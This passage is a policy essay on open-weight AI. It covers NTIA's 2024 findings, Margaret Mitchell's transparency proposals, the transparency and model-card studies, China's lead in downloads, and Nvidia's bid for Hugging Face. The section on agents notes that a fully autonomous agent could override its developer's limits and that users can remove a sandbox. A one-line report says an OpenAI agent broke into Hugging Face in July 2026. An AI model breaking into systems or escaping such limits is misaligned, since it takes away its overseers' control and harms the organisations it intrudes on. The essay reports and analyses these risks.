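In July 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for warning signs and keep the ability to act.

NTIA was much firmer about sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It found that open models had increased the marginal risk, because people could produce such images in quantities that overwhelmed police and platforms. That finding counts against Mitchell's doubt about net harm, or at least against applying it to every kind of misuse. NTIA found the evidence on disinformation mixed and cited researchers who, like Mitchell, think distributing it is harder than producing it.

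The best-documented harm came from models outside the report's formal scope. NTIA's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million. NTIA discussed the smaller models anyway and acknowledged that parameter counts are a poor guide to what a model can do.

NTIA's findings on weapons were soon out of date. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help in making biological or similar weapons than the internet already did. Less than two months later William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the Senate hearing that the company's new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. o1 was a closed model, but NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of closed ones within months or years. Waiting for evidence is therefore risky when a release is irreversible. NTIA conceded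 that proof of danger might arrive only after the weights were public.

### Whether openness spreads power

Mitchell had left TIME's question about concentrated power largely unanswered. In *Open (for Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) dispute the usual case for open weights, which is that they let people build on a powerful model without depending on its maker. They argue that "open" in AI is often closer to marketing than to technical description. Free software needs little more than a computer and programming skill, but large AI systems need "specialized and costly resources currently pooled in the hands of a few" companies (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023). Publishing the weights does not give anyone else those resources. In their 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West add that powerful actors use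 claims about openness to shape policy, whether they praise it as democratic or condemn it as unsafe.

NTIA's figures support the point about resources. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed budget for a National AI Research Resource, a public program to widen access to AI research, was $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was. A large company can gain from releasing a model if outsiders improve its technology for free and competitors have to follow its standards.

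Kapoor and colleagues concede that open weights are unlikely to reduce the power of the chip and computing companies. They see the gains going to people who use the models. Someone who downloads a model can decide what it should refuse, adapt it to a neglected language, and use it on medical records without sending them to the developer. NTIA adds that a dominant company cannot cut off a start-up that has its own copy of the model.

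This reply is partly right. A downloaded model frees its users from the developer, but only for that version. To get a better one, they must wait for another release, and the developer can stop releasing models at any time.

Mitchell's written testimony suggests they did not expect open weights to solve this. In it, Mitchell asks Congress to keep funding the research resource so that important work also happens outside the "few best-resourced companies". Harris also recommends public computing, to widen access without releasing dangerous weights.

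### What the Senate testimony asks for

Open weights also reveal less about a model than the word "open" suggests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the weights do not show where the data came from, how the workers who prepared it were treated or how much energy training used. A company could disclose all of this while keeping its weights private. The testimony makes no recommendation for or against releasing weights, and its section on transparency is about documentation.

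Mitchell calls transparency an "extrinsic value", one that matters for what it makes possible. If the public knows who is responsible for a system's behaviour, people it harms have someone to pursue. Developers who must report how well it works for different groups have a reason to fix poor results, and others can repeat their tests. Mitchell wants documents from four stages of development:

1. Preparing the data. Ideally, the dataset documentation could assure readers that the data contains no illegal or unwanted material and that its creators gave consent.
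2. Training the model and writing the software around it.
3. Evaluating the result, including its performance for different groups and its likely effects on society.
4. Deploying it, with model cards and system cards (the equivalent for a whole product) that ordinary readers can understand.

Before any of this, developers should work out who might use a system and how. Mitchell's chart for this has columns for users and for people affected, each divided into intended and unintended. Its rows cover intended uses, unintended uses and uses for which the system won't work. Unintended users include malicious people and those the developer forgot, and the people affected include those who appear in the training data. For Stable Diffusion, the chart would have prompted its makers to consider a teenager using a photograph of a classmate, as well as the children whose images were already in LAION-5B.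 The chart can't force developers to act on what they find, so Mitchell wants companies to produce evidence of this work for large systems.

Little of this would have to be public. Mitchell would extend restricted disclosure, the confidential inspection already proposed for training data, to the other documents, much as companies show their accounts to financial auditors. Auditors would check whether the training data respects licences and copyright, whether the tests cover foreseeable misuse, and how the data relates to the system's behaviour. Mitchell would rather the law specify what companies must show, such as fair results across groups, than dictate how they build their systems.

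Under this arrangement, accredited auditors could have searched LAION-5B for abuse images without anyone publishing the links. But because the dataset was public, Birhane and other outsiders could start looking without permission, whereas restricted disclosure requires someone to decide first whom to let in. When Senator Alex Padilla asked about an agreement by OpenAI and Anthropic to share models with the government's AI Safety Institute, Mitchell welcomed it but worried that people might pose as researchers to misuse the access. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, expected much of the testing to happen in private, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge.

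Auditors also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. Mitchell, who had to learn the rules alone, asked for an agency that workers could consult before reporting their employer. She called existing protections "virtually meaningless" because companies can easily disguise retaliation. Toner added that many worrying practices in AI break no law, so it is unclear whether whistleblower laws cover the people who report them.

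## 2025–2026: More open-weight models, less disclosure

Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The release briefly upset the stock markets. DeepSeek explained much of how it had built R1 but withheld the dataset and parts of the training process, according to Tech Brew's *What DeepSeek has meant for open model developers* (2025). Researchers at Hugging Face started a project, Open R1, to work out the missing parts. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, said their work had confirmed that R1 was genuine in certain ways.

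In an interview around March 2025, All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, Mitchell called Open R1 "an open source version of DeepSeek" and said that open approaches were now "on par with closed approaches", at least on existing benchmarks (standard tests). This qualification matters because there is a gap between what benchmarks measure and what people use AI systems for. Mitchell was working on better tests at the time to close that gap.

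If a rebuilt model scores as well as R1, DeepSeek's published method probably accounts for most of R1's performance. But the rebuilders still don't have DeepSeek's dataset, so a novelist can't use the rebuilt model to find out whether DeepSeek trained R1 on a particular book.

Open R1 fits a narrower argument that Mitchell made to reporters in Cairo in February 2026. Mitchell said that openness lets outsiders check exaggerated claims and separate technical reality from marketing. As Moho Amer (2026) reports in *Researcher Margaret Mitchell on Power, Privacy, Open AI*, Mitchell also accepted that people can misuse open systems, and said that every technology brings some harm along with its benefits. In 2023 Mitchell had doubted that open-source software did any net harm. The Cairo remark is more cautious, though it leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

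### Open agents, but not fully autonomous ones

Much of Mitchell's work in 2025 concerned AI agents, systems that pursue a user's goal by taking actions such as sending emails or buying things. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. All four authors worked at Hugging Face. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), posted on the company's website the month before, makes the same argument in nearly the same words and sets out a scale of autonomy.

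| Level | What the model's output determines | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's next step | Every function and its timing |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | All the functions available |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Which functions exist and when they run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, how and for how long | The list of high-level functions |
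| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | A high-level definition of the functions |

The objection to the last level is that a system able to write and run any code can override its developer's limits. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. The post gives the example of an agent with access to a bank account, which could make shopping easier but could empty the account. It concludes that the benefits of semi-autonomous agents may outweigh their risks, depending on the task and on how much control people keep.

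The post also recommends open source as a counterbalance to the few powerful organisations that develop agents, because it lets outsiders verify how an agent behaves. Mitchell and colleagues made the same argument in *MIT Technology Review* later that year. Hugging Face's open-source example is smolagents, free software for building agents. Mitchell said it uses a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent's code can't reach the rest of the computer, and comes with advice on keeping people in control.

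The two recommendations are in tension. Anyone who downloads an open agent framework can inspect the sandbox, but they can also remove it and let the model run whatever code it produces. Mitchell's rule against fully autonomous agents therefore depends on developers choosing to follow it. Within weeks of the paper, the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect was promoting its agent Manus as fully autonomous. Mitchell told All Tech Is Human that she and her co-authors had written about worrying things that might happen, "and then Manus just did all that!"

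Verification is also limited because an agent's behaviour depends partly on its model. Outsiders can read the code that connects the model to its tools, but they may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

### What developers disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the best measure of how much developers disclose. In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how each company built its model, what the model is and how people use it. Only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted agreed to report on themselves, down from 74 per cent the year before. For six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers collected the information themselves and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed.

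IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, scored 26. All three release open-weight models, so companies that publish their weights can differ widely in how much else they disclose. xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each.

The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones in every area. But the open group is so small that IBM alone contributes 19 points to its average. A company's business model may matter more than whether it releases weights. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models, perhaps because business customers ask for this information.

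The mean score fell from 58 to 41 in a year. The drop exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies that all scored badly. Without those four, the mean is about 50, so they account for roughly half the fall. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points. Mistral and Meta, which had built their reputations on open weights, lost 37 and 29 points, and OpenAI lost 14.

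Training data was still among the worst areas for transparency. Companies said little about copyright, licences or personal information, the subjects on which Mitchell had most wanted disclosure in 2023 and 2024.

### Model cards in use

Mitchell's first goal at Hugging Face was to make documentation routine. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation on the platform as of June 2024. Developers had reported test results for 15.9 per cent of the 456,545 ready-to-use models and described risks for 2.2 per cent. The count excludes gated models, whose developers may be more careful than most, but these figures are still very low for the platform where Mitchell works.

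The researchers then analysed 7,902 models that had enough information and whose terms met established definitions of open source. After allowing for differences such as a model's age, popularity and size, they found that developers who reported test results were much more likely to describe risks as well. Among 789 models that had entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores, developers were less likely to describe the risks of those that performed better.

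This is a correlation, and people who tune models to climb a ranking may care less about paperwork. But the incentive is clear, because the ranking rewarded accuracy and gave no credit for admitting faults. Writing about risks is also hard. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a 2022 user study by Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, in which people found the risks section the longest and most difficult part of a model card. Hugging Face ran the leaderboard while promoting model cards, so the leaderboard may have weakened the documentation the company was encouraging.

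Popular models appear to be better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the platform in January 2026.

| What the developer provided | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
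| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related keywords. These can appear in a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without any explanation of how the developer tested it or when it fails, and the study found many such warnings. The amount of safety vocabulary depended mostly on the developer. Meta and Google used more of it and Qwen used less, while popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. The earlier analysis of 32,000 cards had found that better cards moderately increased downloads. That could still be true across the whole platform, since Chae and colleagues looked only at models that were already very popular.

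They also found that developers rarely explain which other models helped to train their own, for example by writing its training examples or grading its answers. The number-sequence experiments in *Subliminal Learning* show why this matters. The original model card has a section for training data but no specific field for the model that produced it. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would include one.

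An acceptable use policy lists what users may not do with a model, but many developers undermine their own. About 61 per cent of the 500 models carry permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost no restrictions on use. Alibaba published a usage policy for Qwen but did not mention it in the model cards or licences, and US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that users had no real notice of. Even a binding policy is hard to enforce once people have downloaded the model. Chae and colleagues want developers to write the restrictions into licences made for open-weight models, as BigScience did with BLOOM in 2022.

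These findings support Mitchell's 2024 request for a legal duty to document. They cast some doubt on the hope that a good format and a helpful platform would be enough, since nearly every popular model now has a card but many cards contain little about safety. Neither study tested whether a thorough card helps anyone hold a developer to account.

### Who gained from open release

Open weights have moved influence away from the American companies that once dominated. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, found that Chinese developers received 44.2 per cent of downloads of popular new models, American developers 27.9 per cent, and individual users who uploaded models 13.9 per cent, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. China led for the first time in 2025, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that its lead has since widened. After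 R1, other large Chinese companies also moved toward open releases. Baidu went from no releases on the platform in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*.

In a 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models that others had built from Qwen, the most from any source and 2.6 times the number built from all of Meta's models. Google's models came second, with 82,506 derivatives. Third was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed versions of other developers' models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Unsloth's rank supports the argument that openness spreads power, because it shows that a small group can become influential without training a large model of its own.

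The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports Hugging Face figures showing that 1.5 per cent of the platform's repositories received 99.2 per cent of downloads from January to August 2026. The platform hosts more than two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, so 1.5 per cent would still be about 30,000, too many to call a monopoly. Many of the rest are probably experiments that nobody else needs. Downloads are also a rough measure of power, because software can fetch the same small model repeatedly.

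The derivatives are better evidence of dependence. Developers who build on Qwen can keep using the version they have, whatever Alibaba does next, but they rely on Alibaba for the next version and know little about the data used to train the current one. Qwen, the most popular foundation for new open models, comes from a company that scored 26 out of 100 for transparency. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal and a co-author of *Open (for Business)*, repeated in a 2026 interview for the AI Now Institute that open source does not decentralise power in AI as it arguably did in software. The download figures partly support this. More companies and countries now have influence over open models, and individuals have more choice, but a few large companies still train the models that everyone else adapts.

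### Should governments restrict open weights?

In 2024 NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models and wait for evidence before restricting them. Waiting is harder to defend as these models approach the abilities of the best closed ones. If a closed developer finds a dangerous ability and withholds it, but an open model gains the same ability a few months later, the developer's caution has only delayed public access to it.

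The findings on model cards strengthen this argument. Most popular open-weight models have no use policy, which would be the obvious alternative to restrictions, and a criminal would ignore one anyway. Chae and colleagues note that the safety disclosure rules in the European Union and California apply mainly to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations respectively. Many open-weight models fall below those thresholds, so the law does little to make up for the missing policies. However, Chae and colleagues want better documents and licences, and they do not call for a ban.

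Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has compared restricting AI to tying everyone's hands to prevent punching. He argues that people exaggerated the dangers of GPT-2 and now exaggerate those of newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that open release helps defenders. The comparison with GPT-2 is weak, because a false alarm about a model that could barely write a coherent page is little evidence about the danger of one that can find flaws in software. His point about defenders is stronger where they can use the same models to find and repair those flaws, but open release does little to help the victim of a fake sexual image or a biological attack. Hugging Face's business also depends on open release.

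A harder problem for supporters of restrictions is that no single government controls the supply of open-weight models. In nearly every month of 2026 that The AI Wire covers, Chinese laboratories released the largest ones. An American ban on releasing such models would stop American developers and leave their users to choose among Chinese models. The American government could also forbid Hugging Face to host them, but people would put copies elsewhere, as they did with GPT-4chan. Effective restrictions would probably need an agreement with China, but Delangue hopes talks between the two countries will lead to more openness.

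Restrictions might do less harm than their opponents fear. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads in Hugging Face's history, so a rule that covered only the most capable models would not directly affect most current use. Some small models learn from large open ones, so the rule would harm them indirectly. A rule based on size would also fail to cover small image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

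Mitchell's "gradient of openness" allows a developer to keep a dangerous model's weights private, but it leaves that decision to the developer. Mitchell's emphasis on training data suggests that a government could instead require developers to filter pre-training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, before releasing a model. Someone would then have to inspect the data to check this, and most companies, including the leading open-weight ones, do not currently disclose enough for that.

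### The intrusion and the Nvidia deal

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face published a timeline of the intrusion, and Mitchell praised this as transparency. Prompt disclosure helps other companies protect themselves, so the praise is reasonable, though Mitchell was praising their own employer's account of itself.

On 3 September the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the company's revenue. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised the platform would stay open to all models, clouds and computing hardware. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a share programme for employees who stay.

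Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open weights, has not closed. In October the US Justice Department was looking into whether the deal would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). On 4 December Nvidia was still aiming to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), and the terms still provided for an independent platform that would not favour Nvidia's chips. Even supporters of open weights had conceded in 2024 that publishing them would do little to reduce the power of chip companies such as Nvidia.
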